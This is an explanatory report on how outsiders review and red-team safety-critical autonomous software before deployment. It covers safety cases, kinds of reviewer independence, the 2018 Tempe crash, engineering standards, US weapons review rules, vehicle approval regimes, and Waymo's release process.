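# Independent review and red-teaming of safety-critical autonomous software before deployment

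## What independent review and red-teaming are

Independent review and red-teaming are two ways for outsiders to examine a machine before it goes into service. In an independent review, people who did not build the system, and who do not answer to those who did, study its design and the evidence for its safety. A red team plays the adversary and tries, within agreed rules, to make the system fail. Armed forces and space agencies used both methods long before driverless trucks existed. Applying these methods to autonomous software, which chooses and carries out a machine's actions without a person directing each one, is newer and less settled. This report covers autonomous software that is also safety-critical, meaning that its failure can kill or injure people or cause serious damage.

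A typical decision is whether a truck may drive on a public highway with nobody behind the wheel. Aurora Innovation, a self-driving freight company in Pittsburgh, made that decision for its second generation of trucks in July 2026. Aurora (2026) announced that before the launch it had "closed its Safety Case" for the new truck and hardware, meaning the company judged that they met the standard it had set for driving without a person at the wheel. Its driving system had by then covered nearly 440,000 driverless miles.

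In 2025, PACCAR, which made the base vehicle for Aurora's first-generation trucks, asked for a person in the driver's seat because some parts of the vehicle were prototypes. In *Updating Our Driverless Operations*, Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson (2025), replied that the company's safety case, with 2.7 million tests covering nearly 10,000 requirements, showed this was unnecessary. Aurora still moved its observer from the back seat to the front, but gave the observer no driving duties. The 2026 trucks use another manufacturer's vehicle and, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora unveils its second-generation autonomous trucks* (2026), require no human in the cab. PACCAR was hardly an independent reviewer, since its own parts were on the road, but its request added a second judgement to Aurora's.

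The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) says that three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development starts, and three must approve it again before troops receive it. Such weapons can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are among the three both times. The approving officials rank above the programme that builds the weapon, but they belong to the department acquiring it.

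### Assurance and the safety case

Whoever decides whether to deploy a system needs assurance, which means justified confidence that the system has a stated property, such as being acceptably safe for a given use. Safety is hard to prove because doing so would mean proving that hazards do not exist, and, as the Department of Defense points out, it is far easier to prove that something exists than that it does not. For example, no number of crash-free miles can prove that a truck cannot crash.

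Developers of autonomous vehicles often deal with this by writing a safety case, which is an argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Aurora starts from the claim that its vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads and splits it into five smaller claims, including one about normal driving and one about driving with a fault. Engineers keep splitting until each claim is narrow enough to check. Aurora counts hundreds of claims and thousands of pieces of evidence in its framework, which it then tailors to individual vehicles.

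A single strand might run as follows. The claim paraphrases one of Aurora's five; the other two lines are invented for illustration.

- **Claim:** The truck is acceptably safe when one of its parts fails.
- **Argument:** If the main forward sensor fails, the remaining sensors detect obstacles far enough ahead for the truck to pull over safely.
- **Evidence:** In 500 test-track runs, engineers switched off the main sensor at highway speed, and the truck pulled over safely every time.

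People tend to leave out the argument that connects the evidence to the claim. In *An Overview of the Safety Case Framework*, a 2021 presentation for Aurora, Chan Lieu called an argument without evidence "baseless" and evidence without an argument "trivial". Five hundred good runs do little to support a claim until somebody explains why those runs, rather than others, bear on it.

A reviewer can challenge that explanation. Suppose all 500 runs took place on a dry track in daylight, but the truck's operational design domain, the conditions in which its makers intend it to work, includes rain and darkness. The reviewer has found a defeater, which is a specific reason to doubt a claim, a step of reasoning or a piece of evidence. The developer can answer it by adding wet night-time runs, by withdrawing the truck from rain and darkness, or by showing that the sensors concerned work as well in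 those conditions as they do in dry daylight. A vague worry that the truck "might not be safe" can't be answered in these ways.

### Kinds of check

Several activities are called review or testing, and a company that has done one has not necessarily done another.

| Check | Question | Evidence | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal review | Do we, the builders, think that the system meets its safety requirements? | Design documents, code, test logs and the builders' own knowledge | Whether the builders share a blind spot or gave way to a deadline |
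| Independent review | Do the argument and evidence justify the claim of safety for this use? | The safety case and the material behind it, sometimes with fresh analysis or tests | How the system behaves where both the evidence and the reviewers' questions run out |
| Audit | Does the organisation or process meet a named standard? | Procedures, records and interviews | Whether this version of the vehicle behaves safely |
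| Acceptance testing | Does the delivered system pass the tests in the contract? | Results of those tests | How it behaves in conditions that the contract left out |
| Red-teaming | Can an adversary with stated means make the system fail? | Attacks on the real system, a part of it or a simulation | That no other attack would work, or how often the system fails in ordinary use |

An audit of a company's safety programmes is different from a review of the vehicle itself. The robotaxi company Waymo (2025) reported that the testing and certification firm TÜV SÜD had spent several months auditing two Waymo programmes against industry standards and best practices. One was the programme for its safety case, and the other was remote assistance, in which people give the vehicles contextual information. Such an audit can establish that a company has a sound way of arguing for safety and follows it,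 but a particular software release could still contain a dangerous fault.

Independent verification and validation is a long-running form of independent review, which NASA requires for its human spaceflight projects and other costly or high-risk missions. In the definitions that NASA's *IVV 09-1* (2023) takes from an engineering standard, verification gathers objective evidence that software conforms to its requirements, and validation gathers evidence that it solves the right problem and meets its users' needs. For example, a self-driving truck that always stops at red lights may satisfy its specification, but the specification is at fault if a police officer is waving traffic through the light, and only validation would reveal this.

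NASA's analysts ask three questions about all software: whether it will do what it should, whether it will avoid doing what it should not, and whether it will respond as expected under adverse conditions. Ordinary requirements testing mostly addresses the first question. The second is much more open-ended, because nobody can list everything an autonomous truck should not do.

Red-teaming differs from the other checks in method, and it need not be independent. A developer can employ its own red team, whose members know the system well but report to the manager who wants to ship it. An outside team may be independent of that manager but know far less about the system, depending on its access level (how much the developer lets it see). Red-teaming can also continue after launch. The Department of Defense recommends red teams for systems already in the field, because complete testing beforehand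 is often impossible and many of the most serious failures are very rare.

Aurora's list of possible evidence for a claim includes peer reviews, audits, assessments and test results. An outsider's report may therefore become one item in the developer's own safety case, with the developer deciding how much weight to give it.

### Three kinds of independence

"Independent" can mean several things. NASA's *SWE-141*, the agency's handbook page on the subject, separates three.

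Technical independence means that the reviewers took no part in developing the system, so they don't bring the builders' assumptions to it and may notice errors that the builders no longer see. Managerial independence means that the reviewers have a separate chain of command and decide what to examine, how and when. Financial independence means that somebody outside the development organisation controls the review budget, so the developer cannot cut funding for an unwelcome review.

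A reviewer can have one kind of independence and lack another. In *Independence and Safety*, a draft section of a 2025 book, the safety engineer Philip Koopman imagines an assessor who must decide whether a robotaxi is safe enough for public roads. The assessor works for the head of engineering, who will get a large bonus if the sign-off comes on time and has promised to fire anyone who withholds it. If the assessor wrote none of the software, they have technical independence but no managerial independence, which good intentions cannot reliably replace.

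Koopman gives two subtler cases. In the first, nobody pressures the assessor, but the assessor holds stock options worth a few million dollars that will become worthless if the company misses its deadline. NASA's rule about who controls the budget would not cover this case, because the money at stake is the assessor's own. In the second, an outside consultancy helps a company prepare for an assessment and then carries it out. The consultants have their own management, but they are assessing work they helped write.

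Koopman considers reviewers independent if they have no substantive incentive to reach a particular result beyond the duty to exercise sound professional judgement. Some safety standards instead grade independence in levels, based on reviewers' positions on an organisation chart. Koopman also requires reviewers to be competent, which people do not usually count as part of independence. The requirement is reasonable because a board of experts in vehicle operations may be free of pressure and still accept a weak argument about machine learning if no member can see what is wrong with it.

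### Why autonomous software is harder to review

Older control software was never easy to review, but a reviewer could usually compare it with a written requirement. For example, an engineer wrote down that the brakes must release when a wheel locks, a programmer wrote code to do that, and a reviewer could trace the code to the requirement. If the designers had overlooked something, a driver or pilot was often there to notice and compensate. With autonomous software, it is harder to check the software against written requirements, and a person is less likely to be there to compensate for what the designers missed.

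Much autonomous software consists of learned components, which developers train on examples instead of programming line by line. The Department of Defense gives the example of a vision component that seems to recognise stop signs but actually responds to a certain shade of red, whatever the shape. It might pass every test that contains a real stop sign and then halt the vehicle in front of a red awning. Reading the code would not reveal the error, because the pattern came from the training data. The department adds that large conventional programs can be nearly as hard to analyse, so machine learning worsens an old problem more than it creates a new one.

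The range of situations is a separate difficulty, because weather, light, road surface, vegetation, pedestrians, animals and other vehicles can all vary at once. The Department of Defense estimates that the possible combinations for an autonomous system could easily run to billions or trillions. Ten factors with ten settings each give ten billion combinations. If every one of Aurora's 2.7 million tests had tried a different one, they would have covered fewer than three in every ten thousand of these.

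Aurora restricts where its trucks drive and has no need to test combinations that cannot occur there, so that figure is not a criticism of the company. But a reviewer can learn little from the number of tests alone, and has to ask how the developer chose them and why good results in the tested conditions should carry over to untested ones. Code coverage, the share of a program's code that runs during testing, does not answer this question, because tests can run every line of a program without including a condition such as fog.

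A review examines one version of the software, which developers may replace soon afterward. The new version may be better on average but worse in some situation that the old one handled well. US policy on autonomous weapons therefore requires new checks after a change, to make sure that critical safety features have not degraded. Engineers can reduce retesting by isolating safety-critical code, so that a minor change elsewhere needs only a limited retest. A few systems also alter themselves while in use, so a test result describes them only as they were when tested. The Department of Defense gives the example of a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches, learns to avoid brown surfaces, and may then avoid brown ground that is passable.

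A rare failure is more serious when an attacker can cause it deliberately. Suppose a vehicle misreads its surroundings in one situation out of a million. If situations arise by chance, the failure may be tolerable, and enough driving will give an estimate of how often it happens. But an attacker who discovers the situation can produce it every time. Small, carefully chosen changes to the input can cause errors in learned components, and attackers can jam or falsify the data links that many autonomous machines rely on. With no operator on board, there may be nobody to notice that the information makes no sense. Testers therefore need a threat model, which is a statement of who might attack, what they want, what they know and what they can do. If the threat model is wrong, even a well-designed test will address the wrong threat.

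People who accept these difficulties disagree about what outsiders should do. Advocates of mandatory review hold that no developer should put a safety-critical autonomous system into service until independent reviewers have examined it. Others would leave that decision to the developer, who knows the system best and is responsible for what it does. A third group, which came out of security work, argues that only an attack can test a system that will face adversaries. The most sceptical view is that neither a review nor a failed attack measures risk, because neither gives an estimate of how often the system will cause harm in service.

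## The case for requiring outside review before deployment

People who want mandatory review usually start with the incentives inside a company. Koopman argues that a launch deadline puts pressure on everyone with the power to stop a launch. Even the chief executive may lose their job over a late launch if the next round of investment depends on meeting the deadline. So an engineer who objects can't count on finding someone more senior who is more willing to wait.

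Koopman argues that the fear of being exposed by crashes may not stop a company from releasing a dangerous vehicle. A system that is somewhat too dangerous can run for a long time without a serious crash, and by the time one happens, the people who approved it may have collected their bonuses or sold their shares. About 1.2 people die on US roads for every 100 million miles driven. By a rough calculation, a fleet ten times as deadly would cause an average of 0.12 deaths in its first million miles. It would therefore have a nearly 89% chance of killing nobody in that time, and the executive who launched it would probably seem to have made the right decision.

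Besides facing deadlines, developers share assumptions. A team that expects pedestrians to cross at crosswalks will tend to write and test its software for that case. Koopman also cites complacency, and notes that engineers often don't know why a safety requirement exists, which makes the requirement easy to drop when time is short.

A review also needs consequences. Koopman asks whether a negative assessment blocks the release, produces a list of mandatory repairs, or is advice that managers can ignore, and whether anybody writes it down. If a company cannot release without a positive assessment, managers who want to launch on time need the assessment to succeed, so deadline pressure encourages safety instead of undermining it.

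This argument rests on incentives, and Koopman gives no figures for how often they lead to a bad release. It supports independent review, which a large company could in principle provide with its own staff. The case for outside review also assumes that everyone in a company has a stake in the launch when the company's survival depends on it. That seems plausible for a start-up and less so for a big manufacturer with many products.

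### The crash in Tempe

Advocates most often cite the death of a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. A Volvo running Uber's experimental driving system hit her as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but cannot make rules, published its findings the next year.

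According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), Uber's software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, with the car at 45 mph. At that speed a car covers about 110 metres in 5.6 seconds, and hard braking on a dry road would stop it in roughly 30 metres. But the software never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. By the time it determined that a collision was imminent, the situation exceeded what Uber had designed the braking to handle. The design also ruled out emergency braking merely to soften a crash, and left that to the person in the driver's seat, who was looking down towards her phone until about a second before impact.

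The National Transportation Safety Board named the safety operator's inattention as the probable cause of the fatal 2018 Uber test-vehicle crash in Tempe, Arizona. It listed Uber's weak risk assessment and poor oversight of operators as contributing factors, along with Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had switched off the Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking without fully replacing them.

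Anyone with access to Uber's plans and records could have seen much of this before the crash. Claims Journal's *Fatal Self-Driving Uber Crash Prompts Call for Tighter Oversight* (2019) reported that Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division of its own and no formal safety plan. Uber had removed the second operator from its cars, and managers rarely checked on the remaining one, although they were able to, according to *Inadequate safety culture contributed to fatal Uber automated test vehicle crash*, a summary by the European road-safety group ETSC. Its test vehicles had already been in 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, most of them minor. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* found that Arizona had asked developers for no safety information.

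Even without access to the source code, a reviewer could have asked what would stop the car if the operator looked away. The Tempe crash is therefore good evidence that a review could have found the problem, but weaker evidence that it would have, since a reviewer in 2017 might have accepted an attentive operator as a sufficient safeguard, as Uber did. Experiments on what reviewers find are more direct evidence of this than one crash seen in hindsight.

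The NTSB proposed a fairly modest remedy. It asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle regulator, to make developers submit a safety self-assessment before testing on public roads. It also asked for a process to evaluate those assessments, and NHTSA (2020) repeated the wording of that request in its reply. Developers would still write the assessments, but a public body would judge whether the safeguards were adequate. The NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* also urges states to require an application before testing. These measures would have been a real change in the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

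### How standards set the reviewer's distance

Engineering standards had rules for independent assessment long before the Tempe crash. Under these standards, the worse the possible harm, the more independent the assessor must be from the people who did the work.

IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, sorts safety functions into four integrity levels, with level 4 the most demanding. At level 1, an independent person may carry out the safety assessment. Level 2 requires an independent person or department, level 3 an independent department or organisation, and level 4 an independent organisation. Where there is a choice, the more distant assessor is appropriate if the design is novel or complex, or if the developer has little experience of similar designs. A learned driving system would often meet all of those conditions.

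ISO 26262 adapts this approach to road vehicles. As Koopman summarises it, the assessor may have to be a different person from the author, or come from outside the author's team or department. To find out which applies, engineers first score a hazard for severity (up to 3), exposure, meaning how often the vehicle is in the situation (up to 4), and controllability, meaning how hard it is for people to avoid the harm (up to 3). If no score is zero, the total gives the same level as the standard's table. A total of 10 is level D, the highest, 9 is C, 8 is B and 7 is A. Anything lower needs only ordinary quality management.

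A truck's brake controller turns a "stop" command into pressure at the brakes. If a fault makes it ignore the command at highway speed, somebody may die, so severity is 3. The rest of the rating depends on how the truck is used and who is in it.

| Circumstances | Severity + exposure + controllability | Level | Who may do the safety assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine highway driving, nobody in the cab and no other way to stop | 3 + 4 + 3 = 10 | D | Someone outside the department, with separate management, resources and release authority |
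| Routine highway driving, and 90–99% of drivers would stop in time with a backup brake | 3 + 4 + 2 = 9 | C | Someone from another team who does not report to the same immediate manager |
| Routine highway driving, and at least 99% of drivers would stop in time | 3 + 4 + 1 = 8 | B | A different person from the author; the standard recommends the assessment but does not insist on it |
| As in the row above, but highway driving is only 1–10% of the truck's operating time | 3 + 3 + 1 = 7 | A | Nobody; the standard asks for no assessment |

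The controller is the same in every row, but removing the driver moves it from level B, where the company may skip the assessment, to level D, where the assessor must come from outside the department. A developer could try to avoid this requirement by scoring the hazard low, so ISO 26262 requires the most independent kind of reviewer for the scoring, whatever the resulting level.

Even at level D, ISO 26262 allows the assessor to be a company employee who reports to the same chief executive as the developers. Koopman objects that the levels assume a traditional car maker, with a competent safety department and managers who don't interfere with it. The standard also deals with faults, but in Tempe the software's misjudgment of what it was tracking did not require a component to fail.

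UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products that Koopman helped write, goes further on both counts. It calls for a safety case that covers the whole product, including mistakes by software that is working as designed. Assessors must disclose possible conflicts of interest and the basis for their claimed competence. They must have taken no part in the engineering, and their management chain must be sufficiently separate from the design team's. For life-critical systems, an external body must also accredit the assessor's independence, so the company can't declare its own employee independent. But UL 4600 is voluntary unless a regulator, an insurer or a customer insists on it.

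### The US rule for autonomous weapons

The US military has required a review of autonomous weapons since 2012 under Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Department of Defense reissued in 2023. The directive requires two approvals, each based on different evidence.

Before formal development, the under secretary for research and engineering signs alongside the two officials who sign at both stages. The three mostly judge the weapon's design, which must let commanders exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force and take account of risks to people and things that are not targets. If the weapon cannot finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, it must break off or ask an operator. The officials also check that there is a plan for realistic testing and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review.

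In the review before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research, and results are required instead of plans. Testing must have assessed the weapon's performance and reliability in realistic conditions, including possible action by an adversary. It must also have demonstrated that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour discovered later. Operators need adequate training, and there must be a system for detecting changes in the environment or incoming data that could cause failures. If the officials withhold approval, the directive's flow chart ends with the words "Do not develop or field the system."

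The directive calls for "sufficient confidence", scaled to the consequences of an unintended engagement, but does not specify how reliable a weapon must be. It leaves the research under secretary to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds. Its glossary defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission.

Several classes of weapon need no senior review. The main ones are semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets an operator has selected, and supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles by firing at incoming objects such as missiles. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for urgent military need, which Human Rights Watch (2023) called a significant loophole.

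For about a decade the rule had little visible effect. Human Rights Watch notes that a department spokesperson reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through the senior review. Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon official, confirmed before the 2023 revision that this was still true, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon's autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*. Perhaps nobody had proposed a weapon that needed the review. But advocates of the revision told Breaking Defense (2023) that the original process was amorphous and that the new text had made it a procedure people could follow, which suggests that some programmes may have avoided it. Either way, the directive's first ten years provide almost no evidence about whether senior review makes weapons safer.

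The rule came under pressure from two directions in 2026. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June, NSPM-11, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The Office of Senator Ruben Gallego quoted one of the memorandum's stated aims, to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", when it announced a letter in which the senator warned against shortening tests or weakening safeguards. The deadline fell in early September, but on 23 September Wood and Hamilton's *Winning by the Rules* (2026) still treated the 2023 process as the one in force.

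Congress, meanwhile, was moving to make the review harder to remove. The defence act for 2026 has a section on notification of waivers, recorded in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the next year's act that would write the existing review process into law and create a repository of failures and near misses, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft makes the Pentagon's operational test office responsible for ensuring that the weapons work as expected against adversaries who adapt. The Pentagon's own budget request would have cut that office's funds by two-thirds, and if the office lost its testers, the review would be much weaker even with the law requiring it.

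CSIS raises a separate problem of scope. People still tend to take "autonomous weapon" to mean the drone or missile, but software that directs hundreds of them may select the targets. Unless the update clearly states that such software counts, senior officials could end up approving each drone without ever examining the program that selects its targets.

### Approval regimes for vehicles

Most large vehicle markets outside the United States require some official approval before a manufacturer can sell an automated vehicle. They differ in who examines the vehicle and what the examiner assesses.

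| Regime | Who assesses | What they assess | Can they refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping | A national approval authority, usually with a technical service that it appoints | The maker's safety documents and safety management, with track and road tests | Yes |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426, on fully automated vehicles | A member state's approval authority, usually with a technical service | The safety concept, the safety management system and test results | Yes, even for a vehicle that meets the rules, if it poses a serious risk |
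| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | The transport secretary | Whether the vehicle can drive itself safely and legally, and whether the company behind it is fit to answer for its driving | Yes; the minister can also suspend or withdraw an authorisation |
| China's pilot scheme, opened in 2023 | The industry ministry, with a technical body that it commissions | The manufacturer's safety capability and the vehicle's test results | Yes; approvals can limit roads and speeds |

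Under the UN system of mutual recognition, countries accept one another's approvals, so a weak authority in one country can let a vehicle into many. Regulation 157 covers only cars that keep their lane on motorways and have a driver ready to take over. In January 2026 UN negotiators finished drafting a much broader regulation for automated driving systems. It combines a safety case with an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, physical tests and monitoring after launch.

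The EU's 2022 regulation already covers vehicles with no driver, such as shuttles and robotaxis in a defined area, though at first it applied only to small production runs. Under the EU's general law on vehicle approval, authorities can refuse a vehicle that meets every written requirement. This power is especially useful for autonomous software, because the people who drafted the requirements cannot have foreseen every way it could fail.

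Britain's Act requires the government to write safety principles that aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This is a higher bar than the average driver, because the average includes driving while drunk or tired. The Act also makes a named company responsible, and that company must show good repute and adequate finances. In 2025 the government set a target of bringing the whole scheme into force in the second half of 2027, so there is no record yet of how strictly ministers will apply it.

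China started with permits for individual models. In December 2025 the industry ministry approved its first two car models that can drive themselves while a driver stands by, and restricted each to named roads and a maximum speed. The ministry has also developed a mandatory national standard so that all manufacturers face the same safety requirements, rather than criteria worked out for each pilot. A model that fails a mandatory standard cannot enter the official catalogue of vehicles approved for sale.

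In all of these regimes, the manufacturer produces most of the evidence, and the authority examines it and runs some tests of its own. They differ from self-certification because the authority can refuse approval. The value of that power depends on whether the examiners know enough to use it.

### Reviews and software updates

The most practical objection is that review is too slow for software. Wood and Hamilton, who support legal and safety review of weapons, concede that testing and evaluation can take longer than building the next version. Retraining a weapon's software on new battlefield data may make it more effective, but an army that waits for a full review of each version will always be using an old one. A late review also wastes work, because developers may already have built several newer versions on top of any defect it finds.

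Advocates can reply that review need not start over with each release. Directive 3000.09 requires a new senior review only when the algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures differ so substantially that the earlier approval no longer covers the weapon. Smaller changes require only routine safety retests, using automated tools where feasible.

Road vehicles have a similar arrangement. Under UN Regulation 156, an authority audits the manufacturer's process for managing updates and certifies it for up to three years. The manufacturer then checks whether each update affects anything the original approval covered. If it does, as a change to the brakes might, the manufacturer must go back to the authority before releasing the update. Otherwise, as with a change to the music player, it can release the update without doing so.

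Wood and Hamilton would go further and place legal and operational advisers inside defence firms while designs are still easy to change. Companies could choose whether to use them. The advisers would probably catch some problems early, but Koopman's rule about consultants applies to them too, so an adviser who helped to shape a design shouldn't later sign it off. Since Wood and Hamilton intend the advisers to add no oversight, somebody else would still have to review the design.

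The weak point of all these schemes is sorting changes into large and small. With conventional code, an engineer can often trace what a change affects. Wood and Hamilton note that in a large learned model, even a small change to the training data can shift behaviour significantly and in ways that are hard to interpret. An update that the developer records as minor may therefore greatly change how the vehicle drives. Under Regulation 156 the manufacturer classifies each update first, and the authority may never see one that the manufacturer has wrongly classed as harmless. Regulators can reduce this risk by defining the classes by behaviour. For example, they could require a new review whenever the vehicle brakes later than before in a fixed set of test scenes, however few lines of code have changed.

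## The case for leaving the decision with the developer

People who would leave the decision with the developer argue that nobody else knows the system as well. The developer's engineers know which parts of the software they rewrote last month and which test results they distrust. The developer also holds the driving data. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the company is one of very few with enough driverless experience to guide its later work. An outside reviewer would have to work from records that the developer selected, or spend months learning to search the full set.

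Few people outside the industry have the skill to review this software, partly because companies hire those who do. In testimony to a House committee, Beuse, Aurora's chief safety officer, described nearly twenty years in public service, including a senior post in vehicle safety research at NHTSA, before leading safety at Uber's self-driving unit and then at Aurora. This is only one example, and the shortage could equally be a reason to train more examiners. But training takes years, and if a regulator required review tomorrow, many of the best candidates would probably be working for the companies under review.

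Developers can also act quickly. In July 2026, Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox recalled all 105 of its vehicles to update software that might not detect heavy smoke, according to Claims Journal's *Amazon's Zoox Wins First US Approval for Paid Robotaxis Without Human Controls* (2026). If an outside body had to approve every update first, Zoox would have had to park the fleet or keep driving with the fault while it waited.

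A developer that runs its own fleet can also expect to pay damages for injuries its vehicles cause, and it loses income when a regulator stops the service. A reviewer who wrongly delays a safe vehicle pays nothing for the crashes that vehicle would have prevented. But liability deters a company only up to the value of what it owns, so a start-up that is about to run out of money has little to lose in court. Executives may also cash out before a crash, as Koopman points out.

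### Self-certification in the United States

The United States already leaves most of this decision to manufacturers. NHTSA writes the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which set requirements for equipment such as brakes, lights and mirrors. The manufacturer decides whether a vehicle meets every applicable standard, certifies that it does, and can then put it on the market without the agency's approval. Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026) explains that NHTSA oversees compliance afterwards and investigates when a certified vehicle appears to fall short.

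Federal vehicle safety standards do not yet cover how software drives. Claims Journal reported that NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, expects the agency to write the first standards that do so before President Trump's term ends. Until then, a robotaxi based on an ordinary car can meet every federal standard even if no one at NHTSA has looked at its driving.

Motional, a robotaxi company that Hyundai backs, is an example. Its *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment (VSSA)* (2026) describes a version of the electric Ioniq 5 that comes off Hyundai's existing assembly lines certified to the applicable federal standards. That certification covers the car, while Motional's Safety Review Board, a group of company leaders, decides whether each software release may go ahead and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. States can add their own conditions, as California does through its permits for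 driverless cars.

### Zoox and Tesla

Self-certification is harder to apply to a vehicle with no steering wheel or pedals, because the people who wrote the federal standards assumed a human driver. Zoox asked NHTSA to waive the standards its vehicle did not meet, and the agency agreed on 29 July 2026. NHTSA determined that the vehicle was as safe as an equivalent one that met the waived standards. It allowed Zoox to deploy up to 2,500 vehicles commercially in each of the next two years, subject to state and local approvals. Zoox must report crashes and inappropriate stops, publish maps of where its vehicles operate and keep its remote operators in the United States. NHTSA can withdraw the exemption if it sees major safety problems.

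On 3 September 2026, Tesla put a small number of Cybercabs into commercial service in Austin, Texas, without asking for an exemption from federal safety standards. The Cybercab has no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, but Tesla told NHTSA that it had certified the car as meeting all applicable federal standards. The agency opened an investigation the day service began, covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the investigation concerns the process and technical data Tesla relied on, including how far the certification depended on Tesla's decision that certain standards were "inapplicable".

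A company that seeks an exemption from a standard accepts that the standard applies, and it needs no exemption if the standard doesn't. DaSilva (2026), in *Tesla Officially Launches Cybercab And Is Immediately Hit With NHTSA Safety Probe*, reported that Tesla insists the federal rules on manual controls do not apply to the Cybercab. Stan (2026), in *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*, pointed out that self-certification is the normal route, not a shortcut Tesla invented. It is unresolved whether a company can use that route for a car without the controls that the standards specify. NHTSA has proposed dropping the brake-pedal requirement for vehicles that only drive themselves, but the existing standards stay in force until it finishes rewriting them.

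Both cases were about equipment. Morrison said that Zoox's systems exceeded the equivalent requirements, but that NHTSA still wanted to make sure the driving system would "operate appropriately". NHTSA could accept everything in Tesla's certification without judging how well a Cybercab drives.

### How Waymo approves a release

There is no federal standard for driving software, so much depends on the developer's own process. Waymo has described its process in unusual detail. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), written entirely by Waymo employees, lists twelve criteria that the company applies to each candidate release. It assigns each criterion to one or more of three layers. The architectural layer is the vehicle with its sensors and computers, the behavioural layer is how the vehicle drives, and the operational layer is the service around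 it, including remote assistance and maintenance.

| Layer | Criterion | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|---|
| All three | System safety | Hazards from faults, gaps in the design and foreseeable misuse |
| All three | Verification and validation | Whether each requirement has passed its checks, and the risk from any that has not |
| All three | Risk management | Whether staff resolve the larger remaining risks on time |
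| All three | Field safety | New sources of harm in vehicles already on the road |
| Architectural | Cybersecurity | How hard an attack would be and how much harm it could do |
| Architectural and behavioural | Conservative severity estimates | The worst plausible result of each reported bug |
| Behavioural | Collision avoidance testing | How well the software avoids crashes when another road user creates the danger |
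| Behavioural | Predicted collision risk | Expected crashes per million miles at each level of severity, against a human benchmark |
| Behavioural | Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and stranded vehicles |
| Behavioural | Rules of the road | How reliably the software obeys traffic law |
| Behavioural | Vulnerable road users | Driving near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
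| Behavioural | High-severity assessment | Performance in situations with a high potential for injury, and how often staff discover new ones |

According to *Safe to Deploy*, Waymo carries out this review before it releases safety-relevant software updates, moves into new areas or introduces new vehicles. An owner inside the company oversees the method for each criterion and writes a report on the release. A steering committee of senior technical and management leaders reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation, and a Safety Board makes the final decision. The board also approves the targets before the evaluation begins, which makes it harder to lower a target after a disappointing result.

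The board can attach limits to an approval. For example, it can cap the fleet's mileage, keep the release out of dense fog or start with a few vehicles in one city. No criterion can formally block a release by itself, although Waymo says single events have blocked whole deployments.

Favarò and colleagues argue that nobody can yet add such different risks into one complete figure, so the board has to combine the twelve results by judgement. Zoox does add up its projected risks, and it compares the total with US crash data adjusted for the roads and conditions where it operates, according to Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026). Opponents of mandatory review can fairly say that a regulator would have to choose between such methods before engineers have settled which works best, although for now each company chooses the method by which it judges itself.

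At Waymo, the team that writes the safety case is separate from the people who develop and run the tests, and another internal reviewer checks the case for bias. In NASA's terms, this gives the reviewers a good deal of technical independence. But they are still Waymo employees, so they lack the independence of an outside organisation.

### One criterion applied to a software update

Suppose an update changes how Waymo's software predicts the movements of cars and cyclists at junctions. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how staff test new software. They run it through simulated scenarios in which another road user creates a danger, record whether the car crashes and whether the crash would cause serious injury, and then combine the results.

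Waymo compares the software with a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the danger. A scenario counts in the software's favour if the software does better than the model, and against it if the software does worse. Each group of scenarios has its own minimum score. The numbers below are invented and, for simplicity, reflect only whether a crash happens.

| | Cars pulling out of side streets | Cyclists crossing |
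|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | 200 | 100 |
| Only the software avoids the crash | 20 | 4 |
| Only the model driver avoids the crash | 5 | 7 |
| Same outcome for both | 175 | 89 |
| Net score | +15 | −3 |
| Minimum score | +10 | 0 |
| Result | Pass | Fail |

If Waymo pooled all 300 scenarios, the score would be +12, which would hide the problem with cyclists. With separate groups, the criterion's owner has to report the problem, and the result is also used in the criterion on vulnerable road users. The steering committee might recommend sending the update back to the engineers. Since no criterion can block a release by itself, the committee could instead recommend a limited release, and the Safety Board would decide.

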